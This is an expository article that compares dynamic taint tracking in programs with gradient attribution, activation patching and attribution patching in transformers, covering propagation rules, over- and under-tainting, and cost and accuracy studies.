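# Dynamic taint tracking compared with gradient attribution and attribution patching

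## Tracing what influenced an output, in programs and in transformers

Dynamic taint tracking is a computer security technique for finding which inputs of a running program affected which later values. The analyst marks some input, such as the bytes that arrive from the network, with a taint label, and a monitoring tool passes the label on to every value the program computes from that input. Each value either has the label or doesn't. People who study neural networks similarly want to know which words of a prompt, or which parts inside the network, influenced a given output. Two of their methods that take little compute are gradient attribution and attribution patching, which use calculus to give each candidate a signed number instead of a label.

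Earlier papers have linked the two problems. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) likens studying transformers to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Fine Grained Dataflow Tracking with Proximal Gradients* (Ryan, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tests taint labels directly against gradients, but on ordinary programs such as file parsers. There is no such test for transformers, so anyone who wants the comparison has to assemble it from separate studies of each method.

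### A program run

Taint tracking follows a program run as a long sequence of small steps. The processor keeps a few values in registers (fast storage slots) and the rest in memory, a numbered array of cells. A step may copy a value, combine two values into a new one, or determine which instruction comes next. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley model these steps in a small language in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*. One of their examples has three lines. The first doubles an input and stores the result as x. The second adds 5 to x and stores the result as y. The third jumps to statement number y. With an input of 20, x becomes 40 and y becomes 45, so the program tries to continue from statement 45.

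The third line is dangerous because whoever supplies the input also chooses which code runs next. The input here is the source, the term for the input whose influence the analyst wants to trace. The jump address is the sink, the later value that the analyst checks for that influence.

An attacker can exploit a program that copies a network message into a fixed stretch of memory without checking its length. If the message is too long, the excess spills into neighbouring cells, one of which may hold a return address, the place where execution resumes once the current function has finished. *Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits* (Newsome and Song, 2005) starts from the idea that jump addresses should normally come from the program's own code, not from outside. Its tool, TaintCheck, marks whatever arrives from a network socket, follows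 the marks through the run, and raises an alarm when the program is about to use a marked value as a jump address. The check happens at the moment of use, so it doesn't matter how the attacker's data got there. Input can legitimately affect a jump address when a program uses it as an offset into a table of such addresses, after checking that the offset is in range, but Newsome and Song found no case of this in their tests.

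### A transformer's forward pass

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. Like a program run, its forward pass, the calculation that turns a prompt into an output, is a list of operations on stored numbers. Unlike a program, which can take different branches for different inputs, a standard transformer performs the same operations in the same order for every prompt of a given length.

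*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer's operations in order. The text is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A learned table supplies a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and this vector is the starting value of that token's residual stream. Each later layer adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of the layers so far. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it. It is a few hundred numbers wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

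Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's. A head multiplies each token's stream by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. To find out how much token *i* should receive from an earlier token *j*, the head takes the dot product of *i*'s query with *j*'s key. It then applies softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for token *i* is the weighted sum of the values, passed through one more matrix:

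$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum also includes token *i* itself. The values contain the information that moves, and the queries and keys determine where it comes from.

The second part of the layer is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers. Those numbers are the activations of its neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. A second matrix converts them back into a vector that goes into the stream. (A normalisation step, which rescales the stream, usually comes before each of the two parts.)

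After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream of the last token into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. To study a particular behaviour, researchers reduce these to one number, the metric, such as the log-probability of the correct token or the difference between the logits of two rival answers. The metric is the sink, and the candidates for influence are the prompt tokens and the components inside the model, such as a head, a query vector or a neuron, usually counted separately at each token position.

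Because the residual stream is a sum, Ferrando and colleagues can split the logits into one term per component. Each term measures only the component's direct contribution, not its full influence. The component also changes the input to every later layer, and those indirect effects are counted in other components' terms.

### Gradients and backpropagation

A gradient answers a question about small changes: if one number in the calculation went up slightly and the others at that stage stayed put, how much would the output move, per unit of change? The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) works through the function

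$$y = \ln(x_1) + x_1 x_2 - \sin(x_2)$$

at the point where x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 5, which makes y about 11.65. There are two routes from x₁ to y. Through the logarithm, a small change in x₁ reaches y at half its size. Through the product it reaches y multiplied by the other factor, 5. The routes add up, so the derivative is 5.5. Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.01 does increase y by almost exactly 0.055. A larger step is another matter: if x₁ goes from 2 to 4, the gradient predicts a rise of 11, and the true rise is about 10.69.

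Backpropagation does this for calculations of any length. The computer first runs the function forward and keeps the intermediate values. Then it works backward from the output, multiplying the derivative so far by the derivative of each operation. Where several routes meet, it adds their derivatives. In the example, one backward sweep produces both derivatives, 5.5 for x₁ and about 1.72 for x₂.

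The method is so useful because it takes little computation. For a function with a single output, one backward sweep gives the derivative with respect to every input and every intermediate value, however many there are. In a transformer with a metric at the end, one sweep therefore gives a gradient for every head and every neuron at every position. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, the whole calculation typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function, and always less than six times. The drawback is memory use, which in the worst case grows with the number of operations.

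### Influence by intervention

Taint labels and gradients are both proxies for influence. To check them, researchers in either field change a value, rerun the program or model, and see whether the output changes.

For programs, the experiment comes up in fuzzing, which is software testing by means of large numbers of altered inputs. Xie, Zhang and She (2025), in *ZTaint-Havoc*, describe the standard procedure. The tester runs the program on an input and records the values that decide each of its branches. Then the tester changes one byte, reruns the program and compares. If any of the recorded values differs, that byte influences the program's branching. In symbols, byte *i* of an input *x* influences a sink *s* if

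$$s(x \text{ with byte } i \text{ altered}) \neq s(x)$$

A single alteration can miss a real dependence, since some changes happen to leave the sink's value the same. To build a reference for scoring their tools, Ryan and colleagues therefore altered every byte in ten ways. They set it to 0, set it to 255, and flipped each of its eight bits in turn. They kept only the reruns that followed the same path through the program as the original, so their reference leaves out influence that works by sending the program down a different branch.

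The crudest way to trace influence in a transformer is to delete a token from the prompt and see how far the probability of the answer falls. The usual way to test an internal component is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". This is the clean prompt, the one under study. The contrast prompt, "The Louvre is in", differs only in the landmark. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, describes the experiment as three forward passes. The first two are ordinary runs, one on each prompt. The third runs the clean prompt again but overwrites one component's activation with its value from the contrast run, and the later layers compute their results from the replacement.

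Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give the definition formally. With *M* for the model, *L* for the metric and *n* for the component, the effect is

$$I(n) = L\big(M(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{contrast}})))\big) - L\big(M(x_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

The "do" expression stands for the overwriting. I(n) is the metric with component *n* replaced, minus the metric on the clean run. Suppose the metric is the natural log-probability of "Rome", and the probability is 90% on the clean run and 9% on the patched run. Then I(n) is about −2.3, and the component matters a good deal. If the probability doesn't change, I(n) is zero. When Kramár and colleagues have many prompt pairs, they average I(n) over them and then take the absolute value, because they care about the size of the effect and not its direction.

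The formula has the same form as the test for programs, but with subtraction instead of a "not equal" sign. Its result depends much more on the researcher's choice of inputs. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that process the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead find the components that track the language, and might not affect factual recall. Components that respond identically to both prompts score zero, however essential they are. For example, a head that only registers that the answer must be a place would score zero in the Louvre experiment.

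Researchers also run the experiment in the opposite direction, putting clean activations into the contrast run to see which restore the original answer. The two directions can disagree, for instance when one component takes over another's role. This is one reason to treat intervention as a good but imperfect reference.

### Two kinds of error

Given a reference, we can count a method's mistakes. A false positive is a candidate the method flags even though changing it has no effect, and a false negative is one the method misses even though changing it has an effect. For taint labels, these errors are called over-tainting and under-tainting. Schwartz and colleagues note that in attack detection, over-tainting typically causes a false alarm, while under-tainting lets a real attack through.

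Their definition of over-tainting is slightly narrower than the experimental one. They count a value as over-tainted only if the program did not derive it from the source at all, while the experimental definition also includes derived values that no change to the source can affect. For example, x − x derives from x but is always zero, so a label on the result is a false positive by the experimental standard. That standard is the one that matters for a comparison with gradients.

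Precision and recall summarize a method's errors. Precision is the share of flagged candidates that have a real effect, and recall is the share of candidates with a real effect that the method flags. If 10 bytes of a 100-byte file influence the sink and a tool marks 40 bytes, including 9 of those 10, its recall is 90% and its precision is 22.5%. A tool that marked every byte would have perfect recall but be useless, so Ryan and colleagues also report the F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. The first tool's F1 score is 36%.

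Attribution methods rank components rather than marking them, so these ratios only make sense after someone chooses a cutoff, for example by counting the top thousand components as flagged.

### What exhaustive checking costs

Intervention is the reference, but it takes at least one run per candidate, which limits where it can be used. Ryan and colleagues tried ten alterations per byte, which comes to about ten thousand runs for a file of a thousand bytes, so they kept their test files below one kilobyte. A one-megabyte file would take ten million runs.

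Testing every component separately is far less practical in a transformer than in a program. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The model has roughly 2.6 million neurons, and each is a separate candidate at every token position. At a thousand forward passes a second, testing them all for a single pair of prompts would take a month.

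Propagation avoids the sweep by carrying the information along with the calculation. TaintCheck slowed server programs by a factor of 1.5 to 40, which is a lot for a busy server but far less than ten thousand reruns would. Attribution patching, which estimates I(n) from the gradient and the difference in activation, needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calculates the saving for the attention heads of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. It has 1,200 heads, so a prompt of 100 tokens gives 120,000 candidates, and testing each one separately takes 120,000 forward passes. The gradient method takes about as much compute as four forward passes, which makes it about 30,000 times faster.

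In practice, propagating taint can take more computation than rerunning the program. Xie and colleagues report that taint tracking has a large overhead and fails to scale to large real-world programs. Fuzzing researchers turned to rerunning the program as a lighter alternative. Xie's method avoids even these extra runs by inferring each byte's influence from the runs a fuzzer already makes on altered inputs, with an overhead of about 4% on one benchmark suite and 13% on another. Researchers don't routinely fuzz a language model's neurons this way, so the sweep there needs extra runs.

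The obvious compromise is to use the faster estimate to decide which components to test with the slower method. Kramár and colleagues rank all components by attribution patching, then run activation patching on them one at a time from the top. This deals with false positives, because a component that ranks high but has little effect fails the test. It does nothing for false negatives, which Nanda likewise considers the more serious error when the aim is to narrow down a search. A component with a large effect but a low estimate ranks far down the list, and finding it could take the full activation patching sweep that the estimate was meant to avoid.

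## How taint labels spread, and where they mark too much or too little

A taint tracker follows one run, without testing other inputs. At each operation, it applies a propagation rule to the operands' labels to get the result's label. Most over-tainting and under-tainting comes from these rules, which pass on too many labels in some cases and too few in others.

### The taint policy

Schwartz and colleagues define the method by extending their small language, in which every value is a 32-bit number. The extension makes each value a pair ⟨v, t⟩, where v is the number and t is its label, either T for tainted or F for untainted. Two extra tables hold the labels, one for variables and one for memory cells, and every entry starts as F.

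A taint policy specifies which operations introduce labels, how labels pass from operands to results, and where the tracker checks them. It is separate from the rest of the machinery, so an analyst can swap one policy for another. The main example is a policy for catching hijacked jumps, with these rules:

| Operation | Label of the result |
|---|---|
| Reading input | T |
| Constant | F |
| Unary operation, such as negation, on a value with label t | t |
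| Assigning a value with label t to a variable | t |
| Binary operation, such as addition, on values with labels t₁ and t₂ | t₁ OR t₂ |
| Loading from memory | the label of the cell's contents, whatever the label of its address |
| Storing to memory | the label of the stored value, whatever the label of the address |

The check comes at jumps. A jump goes ahead only if its target has the label F.

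The three-line program from before doubles an input, adds 5 and jumps to the result. Reading the input gives ⟨20, T⟩, and the constant 2 is ⟨2, F⟩. Their product is ⟨40, T⟩, because T OR F is T, and the assignment copies both the number and the label into x. The second line computes 5 + x and stores the result, ⟨45, T⟩, in y. At the third line, the tracker finds a T on the jump target and stops the program before it jumps to statement 45.

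The labels in this example don't depend on the numbers. An input of 3 would have produced the same three T's. This makes the rules fast to apply, but it also means that they can't distinguish an operation that passes on its operand's influence from one that happens to cancel it. (Some trackers have rules that also take the values into account, which costs more.)

Other applications need other policies. A tracker might mark data from the network but not from a trusted configuration file, or raise an alarm when an addition with a tainted operand overflows 32 bits. It also matters where the tracker checks for taint. When an attacker's message overwrites a return address, the tracker labels the address immediately, but the jump policy raises no alarm until the function returns. Any calls the function makes before then still run, and if one of them changes a file, stopping the program afterwards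 doesn't undo the change.

### Shadow memory and labels that name their source

In a tracker for real programs, the two tables become shadow memory, a separate store with a label for each register and memory location. According to *Cipherfix* (2022), which uses taint tracking to find code that handles secret data, trackers most commonly keep one label per byte. Finer labels take more memory. In *SoK*, a survey and formal analysis of taint trackers, Yan and Yin keep a label for every bit, which roughly doubles the memory the program needs.

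For each instruction that works on data, the tracker inserts extra instructions to update the labels. If a label is one bit, combining two labels takes one bitwise OR. According to *The Taint Rabbit* (2020), the tracker libdft works this way and has an overhead of 1.5× on one set of benchmarks. Many trackers are much slower. *HardTaint* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites overheads of 400% to 3,000%, and reduces its own to about 9% by calculating the labels on another machine. The processor's built-in tracing hardware records only the branches and register values that the second machine can't work out from the program's code.

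A one-bit label shows that a value depends on some source, but not on which one. To find out which bytes of a file reached a sink, an analyst needs richer labels. Clause, Li and Orso, in *Dytan*, attach a set of markings to each value, and the rule for a binary operation becomes the union of two sets instead of an OR. Their example starts with a = 11 and b = 5, which have the markings tₐ and t_b:

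| Statement | Value | Markings |
|---|---|---|
| w = a × 2 | 22 | {tₐ} |
| x = b + 1 | 6 | {t_b} |
| y = w + 1 | 23 | {tₐ} |
| z = x + y | 29 | {tₐ, t_b} |

The tool can also create a new label for each block of data read from a file or network connection, and the user chooses the block size. The sets still don't record how strong an influence is. Raising a by 1 raises z by 2, and raising b by 1 raises z by only 1, but both appear in z's set in the same way. A gradient would measure this difference.

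Some trackers also record the path that taint takes through a program. *Mystra* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for JavaScript and Python that builds a graph as the program runs. Each operation that produces a tainted value adds a node, with links back to the nodes of its tainted operands. When the system raises an alarm, the analyst can follow the links from the sink back to the source.

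### Labels that outlast the dependence

Under the OR rule, one tainted operand is enough to taint a result. A variable loses its label only when the program overwrites it with an untainted value. Over a long run, more and more values therefore carry labels, and the labels become less informative. Schwartz and colleagues call this taint spread, while other researchers call it label creep.

A standard example is b = a XOR a. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ, so any number XORed with itself is 0. Programs for x86 processors, the type in most PCs, often use this to set a register to zero. If a is tainted, the rule gives b the label T OR T, which is T, even though b is 0 for every possible input. This is the same mistake as with x − x. If the program then uses the zeroed register as a counter, the counter gets a false label too, and so does everything the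 program computes from it.

An operation like this, whose result is the same whatever its input, is a constant function. Many trackers handle the well-known cases with a list of exceptions. TaintCheck, for example, recognises the XOR pattern and clears the label. Yan and Yin compared the rules of 19 published trackers. Some had only the plain rules, others also recognised zeroing patterns like this one, and a third group had more elaborate rules. Every tracker had rules that missed real dependences or marked false ones, and many over-tainted heavily.

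To judge a rule, Yan and Yin use the same standard as the byte-altering experiments, but apply it to one operation at a time and to every possible input. Take two inputs to an operation that are identical except in their tainted bits. If the two results differ in a bit that the rule leaves unmarked, the rule has a false negative:

$$\text{untainted parts of } x_1 \text{ and } x_2 \text{ agree, but } f(x_1) \text{ and } f(x_2) \text{ differ in an unmarked bit}$$

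A taint rule produces a false positive when it marks an output bit that stays the same however the tainted input bits change. For many operations, automated solvers can check all cases at once, so the result doesn't depend on which changes someone tried.

Passing this test doesn't prevent over-tainting in a whole program. Yan and Yin give the example of the ARM instruction BIC, which computes x AND (NOT y). When both operands are the same register, the result is always zero, and a rule for the complete instruction can take that into account. Many trackers, however, first translate each instruction into simpler steps, here a NOT followed by an AND. When the tracker reaches the AND, it has two tainted operands and no record that one is the inverse of the other. The AND rule therefore marks the result as tainted, which would be correct for unrelated operands but is wrong here, even though each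 rule is as precise as it can be.

A taint label records that a value depends on a source but not how, so it can't show when two values from the same source cancel out. The derivative of x − x does show the cancellation, because the contributions of +1 and −1 add up to zero.

The sanitization problem is deciding when to remove a label. The clearest case is a constant function, because its output doesn't depend on its input. In other cases, the output still depends on the input, but the dependence doesn't matter for the analyst's purpose. For instance, the output of a cryptographic hash function changes completely with its input, but an attacker can't feasibly find an input that gives a particular output. A policy for attack detection may therefore treat hashes as clean. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that such a policy could also remove the label from the result of a table lookup if the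 program has checked that the index is within the table.

*Mystra* clears the taint label from the result of startsWith, a JavaScript function that tests whether a text begins with certain characters, because the result is only "true" or "false" and contains none of the text. By the experimental standard this is a false negative, since changing the first letter of the text can change the result. The omission matters little to someone looking for injected commands, because a true-or-false result can't contain one. But the rule would be wrong for an analyst who wants to detect influence of any kind, which is what attribution methods try to measure in a transformer.

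### Table lookups and tainted addresses

The jump policy ignores the label of a memory address, and this can hide an attack. Schwartz and colleagues give a program that reads x from the input, loads y from the memory cell at z + x, and jumps to y. Here z is the start of a table of jump addresses, and x selects an entry. The table came with the program, so its contents are clean, and y gets the label F. But if the program doesn't check x, the attacker can use it to reach any cell in memory, and the program jumps to whatever address that cell contains. The tracker raises no alarm, even though the attacker chose the destination, because the address itself didn't come from the input.

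The obvious repair is to give a loaded value a label if either the cell's contents or its address has one:

$$t_{\text{loaded}} = t_{\text{address}} \lor t_{\text{contents}}$$

TaintCheck has this policy as an option, but it can cause false alarms because ordinary programs often look things up in tables. For example, tcpdump, which displays network traffic, uses the first byte of a packet as an index into a table of functions. If the byte is 4, the program gets the address of the function that prints IPv4 packets and jumps to it. Under this policy, that address has a label, so the tracker raises an alarm on every non-trivial run. Newsome and Song found no legitimate jumps of this sort in their tests, but such jumps are not rare. Switch statements, which choose between many alternatives, can cause the same problem.

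Schwartz and colleagues classify the tcpdump case as over-tainting, but the label itself is arguably correct. Changing the first byte does change the jump address, so the earlier experiment would confirm the dependence. The mistake is to conclude that the dependence is dangerous, since the byte can only select one of the program's own printing functions. The tracker's one-bit label is the same whether the byte can select only from a few addresses or can select any address.

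Pointer tainting labels whatever a program reaches through a tainted address. A pointer is an address that the program stores as data. One of the two purposes security researchers have used it for is detecting malware such as keyloggers, which secretly record what somebody types. The analyst taints each keystroke and checks whether a suspicious program ends up with tainted data. If the operating system uses a table to convert key codes to characters, the label is lost at this first step unless taint passes from an address to the value read there. With that rule, however, labels can spread too far. A tainted pointer may lead to a record that contains more pointers, and the rule taints those too, along with whatever they lead to.

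The other purpose is to catch attacks that corrupt memory but leave jump addresses alone, since checking jumps can't reveal them. For instance, an attacker might overwrite a user's privilege level, after which the program runs the same instructions as usual.

Slowinska and Bos argued in 2009 that pointer tainting has serious, inherent problems with false positives and false negatives. They considered it unsuitable for detecting keyloggers automatically. They thought it might have some value against memory corruption, but not on x86 processors. Dalton, Kannan and Kozyrakis replied in *Tainting is not pointless* (2010) that many of these arguments apply only to malware analysis, and that pointer tainting remains promising as a protection against memory corruption. Slowinska and Bos held their position in *Pointer Tainting Still Pointless* (2010), although they wrote in the subtitle that "we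 all see the point of tainting". Dalton, Kannan and Kozyrakis had defended only the use against memory corruption, so the criticism of keylogger detection went largely unanswered. Neither rule for addresses seems to work well for detecting keyloggers, because ignoring taint on addresses loses the keystrokes and propagating it marks far too much data.

### Influence through branches

A source can affect a value without supplying any of the data in it. Clause and colleagues give a function that receives a number *a*, which the analyst has marked:

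1. Set x to 2.
2. If *a* is greater than 10, set x to 1.
3. Set y to 10.
4. Print x and y.

The final value of x depends on *a*, and the final value of y doesn't. But the program assigns only constants to x, and constants are clean under the rules above, so x still ends up with no label. The assignment in step 2 is control-dependent on the test, meaning the test determines whether the assignment happens.

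A rule that taints every value assigned under a tainted test is hard to apply, because a single run doesn't show which assignments depend on the test. Suppose the program tests a tainted variable *a*, which is 20, and the tracker then observes two assignments, x = 1 and y = 10. The first would not have happened with a smaller *a*, while the second would have happened anyway, but the run doesn't reveal this difference. If the tracker marks both, it over-taints y, and if it marks neither, it under-taints x.

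If *a* is 2 instead, the program skips the assignment in step 2, and x keeps the value it had before the test. That value also depends on *a*, since a larger *a* would have changed it, but no operation in this run connects the two. Identifying this control dependence requires considering both sides of the branch, and a single run takes only one.

More runs could help, and so could static analysis, which examines the code without running it. Static analysis can find where the two sides of the branch rejoin, and therefore that step 2 depends on the test and step 3 doesn't. But propagating taint along every control dependence would again spread it too widely. If a program starts by checking whether its input file is valid, almost all of its later work depends on that check, so nearly everything would be labeled.

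Kang, McCamant and colleagues (2011), in *DTA++*, propose propagating extra taint only along certain control dependencies. SoS-VO's *Taint Analysis, 2014*, a digest of research abstracts, describes the targets as data transformations with implicit flows, meaning influence that passes through branches. For example, a routine that converts text to capitals might test whether a letter is "a" and, if so, write the constant "A", then do the same for "b", and so on. The output contains all the information in the input, yet ordinary taint rules would leave every letter of it unlabeled. Propagating taint at these tests restores the missing labels, and leaving most other branches alone avoids marking too much of the rest of the program.

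This compromise solves only part of the problem. Someone has to find the relevant branches first, and branches outside such routines can still carry influence that the tracker misses. A standard transformer has no branches of this kind because its sequence of operations is fixed. Its softmax and other nonlinear functions determine how much of a value gets through, but they are ordinary operations with operands, so a propagation rule can cover them.

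### Missing rules

Some under-tainting happens simply because a rule is wrong or missing. Yan and Yin found unsupported instructions in two trackers, libdft and Minemu. The default rule for addition in libdft also combined labels position by position and ignored carries. Suppose the lower byte of a two-byte number is 255 and tainted, and the upper byte is 0 and clean. Adding 1 sets the lower byte to 0 and carries 1 into the upper byte. If the lower byte had been 254, the upper byte would have stayed at 0. The upper byte therefore depends on the input, but a position-by-position rule leaves it unmarked.

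In languages such as JavaScript, a tracker also can't observe much of the work, because it happens inside built-in functions. The tracker has access to their inputs and outputs but not to the steps between, so each function needs its own rule. *Mystra* includes the example of CVE-2025-61686, a flaw in the web framework React Router. A server would use a value from a cookie in a file path without verifying that the cookie was the one it had issued. An attacker could change the cookie to make the server read other files.

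The data passes through seven built-in operations between the cookie and the file, including one that decodes the text, one that parses it, and one that applies a function to each item of a list. If the rule for any of these operations were missing, the label could be lost and the attack would go unnoticed. A rule that only connects arguments to return values can't describe the list operation, which passes each item to a function in the program and then collects the results. The system therefore has special commands for passing labels into and out of such a function.

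Labels also disappear when data leaves the program. If a program writes tainted text to a file and later reads it back, nothing in shadow memory links the write to the read. The system described in *Mystra* keeps this link by recording each file's name and the labels of the data written to it.

The opposite approach is to assume that an unknown function passes on every label. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019) did this in *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* for built-in functions that they hadn't modelled in detail. The result gets the labels of all the arguments and, if an argument is an object, the labels of all its properties too. This avoids losing labels at the return value, but it gives the result every argument's labels even when it depends on only one argument or on none.

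### What the measurements show

To measure how much the choice of rules matters in real code, Staicu and colleagues ran 56 JavaScript programs with known security problems under several kinds of tracking. The narrowest, ordinary taint tracking, follows data through computations and assignments but ignores branches. The next added observable implicit flows, which are assignments made under a tainted test, as with *a* = 20 in the example above. The broadest also included hidden implicit flows, where the program skipped the assignment, as with *a* = 2.

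To quantify taint spread, they defined the label creep ratio:

$$\text{LCR} = \frac{\text{assignments of labelled values}}{\text{all assignments}}$$

Both numbers count assignments to variables and object fields from the start of the run to the moment of measurement. If a program has made 500 assignments and 100 of them involved labelled values, the ratio is 20%. In most of the programs, the ratio rose steadily during the run. With the broadest kind of tracking, the maximum ratio averaged 20%, which Staicu and colleagues consider fairly low. They attribute it to their policies, which each targeted one known problem. A policy that marked more kinds of input would presumably produce more labels.

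Ordinary taint tracking had a ratio 45.4% smaller than tracking that included observable implicit flows, which come from branches. Adding hidden flows made little difference because only five of the programs had any.

The ratio isn't an error rate, because some of the labels are correct. The security problems that each kind of tracking detected give a better idea of what the extra labels were worth. Ordinary taint tracking caught every problem in the server-side code, including command injection and leaks of old memory contents. It missed browser programs that secretly identify a user's device or find out which sites the user has visited, because the information reached the sink only through observable implicit flows. No problem in the study required tracking hidden implicit flows.

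In five other programs, following the branches produced additional reports, all of them false positives. Such a report could arise in one of the server-side programs, which tests whether a query is a function and, depending on the answer, stores some constants. When the tracker includes implicit flows, it taints these constants. If the program later passed one of them to eval, a JavaScript function that executes text as code, the tracker would report an attack, even though the attacker could only influence whether eval ran, not what it executed.

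Adding observable implicit flows also multiplied the number of operations the tracker had to process by more than 2.5 in the browser programs and in those vulnerable to slow text-pattern matching. The extra tracking exposed the leaks in the browser programs, but in the others it detected nothing that ordinary tracking had missed.

These results favour ignoring branches in non-malicious code, but they come from a hand-picked set of programs with known problems. They are weak evidence about malware, whose writers can deliberately send information through branches. Hough and Bell (2021), in *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships*, are more optimistic about following branches selectively. On popular real-world programs, their policy had the highest F1 score in 43 of 48 tests when compared with existing policies, including an advanced method for limiting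 this kind of over-tainting.

Two studies from 2026 give very different impressions of how accurate taint tracking is. Zhang and colleagues tested the system from *Mystra* on 493 known vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages. It detected 95.5% of them and raised no false alarms on versions in which the maintainers had fixed the flaw. Its recall was 33.2% higher than that of an earlier tracker, NodeMedic-FINE, in the categories both support. Programs took 1.85 times as long to run.

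*Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports much lower precision. It tests a guardrail for software that repairs errors in running programs, which includes a dynamic taint check for dependences. The check flagged all 342 test cases that had a dependence, but also 234 of the 342 that didn't. Its recall was 100% and its precision 59%. Flagging every case would have given the same recall and 50% precision. Many of the false positives came from deliberate caution, because the check flagged variables and transformed expressions when it couldn't establish that they were independent.

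The two results are compatible because a false positive means something different in each test. In the vulnerability test, it is a false alarm at one of a few dangerous operations, such as opening a file or running a command. A tracker can label thousands of values that don't depend on the source and still get a perfect score, as long as none of them reaches such an operation. In the guardrail test, the label itself has to be right. Attribution has to meet this stricter standard because its purpose is to find out which inputs and components matter, so a false label is a wrong answer.

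## How gradients and attribution patching score influence

Taint labels don't record how strong an influence is. Derivatives do, and researchers who study neural networks build their scores from them.

### Gradients as scores

The simplest score for an input is the derivative of the metric with respect to it. A token needs one more step, because the model represents it as a vector, and the backward pass gives a derivative for each number in it. One common way to get a single score is to multiply each number by its derivative and add up the products. This is gradient times input:

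$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_k x_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k}$$

For a vector (2, −1) with derivatives (0.3, 0.5), the score is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

This sum estimates how far the metric would fall if zeros replaced the whole vector, so the score includes an implicit comparison with a zero vector. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method that divides a prediction among its inputs needs a reference point, whether or not its users state one. Many gradient methods use all zeros, but a zero vector doesn't represent any word, so it's hard to say what the comparison means for a sentence.

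### Attribution patching

Activation patching has a clearer reference, the contrast prompt, but needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, keeps the contrast prompt and replaces the extra runs with a gradient. Kramár and colleagues write the estimate for a component *n* as

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{contrast}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big) \cdot \frac{\partial L(M(x_{\text{clean}}))}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n = n(x_{\text{clean}})}$$

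Attribution patching multiplies how far patching would move the activation by how steeply the metric responds to the activation at its clean value. Gradient times input is the same formula with the contrast activation set to zero and the sign reversed.

Suppose a head's output in the Colosseum example has only two numbers, (3, 1) on the clean prompt and (1, 2) on the contrast prompt, and the gradient is (0.4, −0.5). Patching would change the output by (−2, 1), so the estimate is −2 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.5) = −1.3. If the metric is the log-probability of "Rome", then by this estimate patching the head would lower the probability from 90% to about 25%.

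The formula's estimate is exact if the metric changes linearly from the clean activation to the contrast activation. Otherwise, it has a linearization error, which *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces mainly to the layers after the component.

The whole calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the contrast prompt and store every activation again.
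3. Go backward from the metric through the clean run and store the gradient at every activation.
4. For each component, subtract the clean activation from the contrast activation, multiply by the gradient, and add up.

The three passes are the same whichever component we score, so we run them only once. Activation patching needs a separate run for each replacement, because each one changes what the later layers compute. Attribution patching instead uses the gradient to predict how those layers would respond. The last step involves no large matrix multiplications, and Nanda treats the compute it needs as negligible next to that of a forward pass.

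Because the formula is linear, a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Nanda points out that scores for heads in different layers can't be added this way, because some of the earlier head's influence passes through the later head and would be counted twice. The true effects of patching don't have to add up even within a layer. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, patching one may change nothing, while patching both changes the output completely.

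With many prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, so a component with estimates of +1 on half the pairs and −1 on the other half scores 1 instead of 0. They define the true effect by averaging first, so a component can get a high score even when its true effects cancel across prompts. Taking absolute values first seems reasonable for a search, where false negatives are the more serious error.

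Nanda's original version goes in the opposite direction, patching clean activations into the contrast run and taking the gradient there. The formula works either way, but the two estimates can differ because the gradient can be small in one run and large in the other.

Nanda tried the method on GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should end with "Mary". In the contrast prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The estimates were close to those from activation patching for head outputs, queries, keys and values, and for most whole layers. They were poor for the first MLP layer and for the residual stream as a whole. Nanda's explanation is that a straight line approximates small changes well, but replacing the entire stream is a large change.

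According to Zhang and Wang, attribution patching has become a standard tool for finding which parts of a model matter. Many researchers now use variants that multiply the difference in activation by something other than the plain gradient. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two of these variants on five models and six tasks. One averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, and the other replaces the gradient with a signal from a different backward rule.

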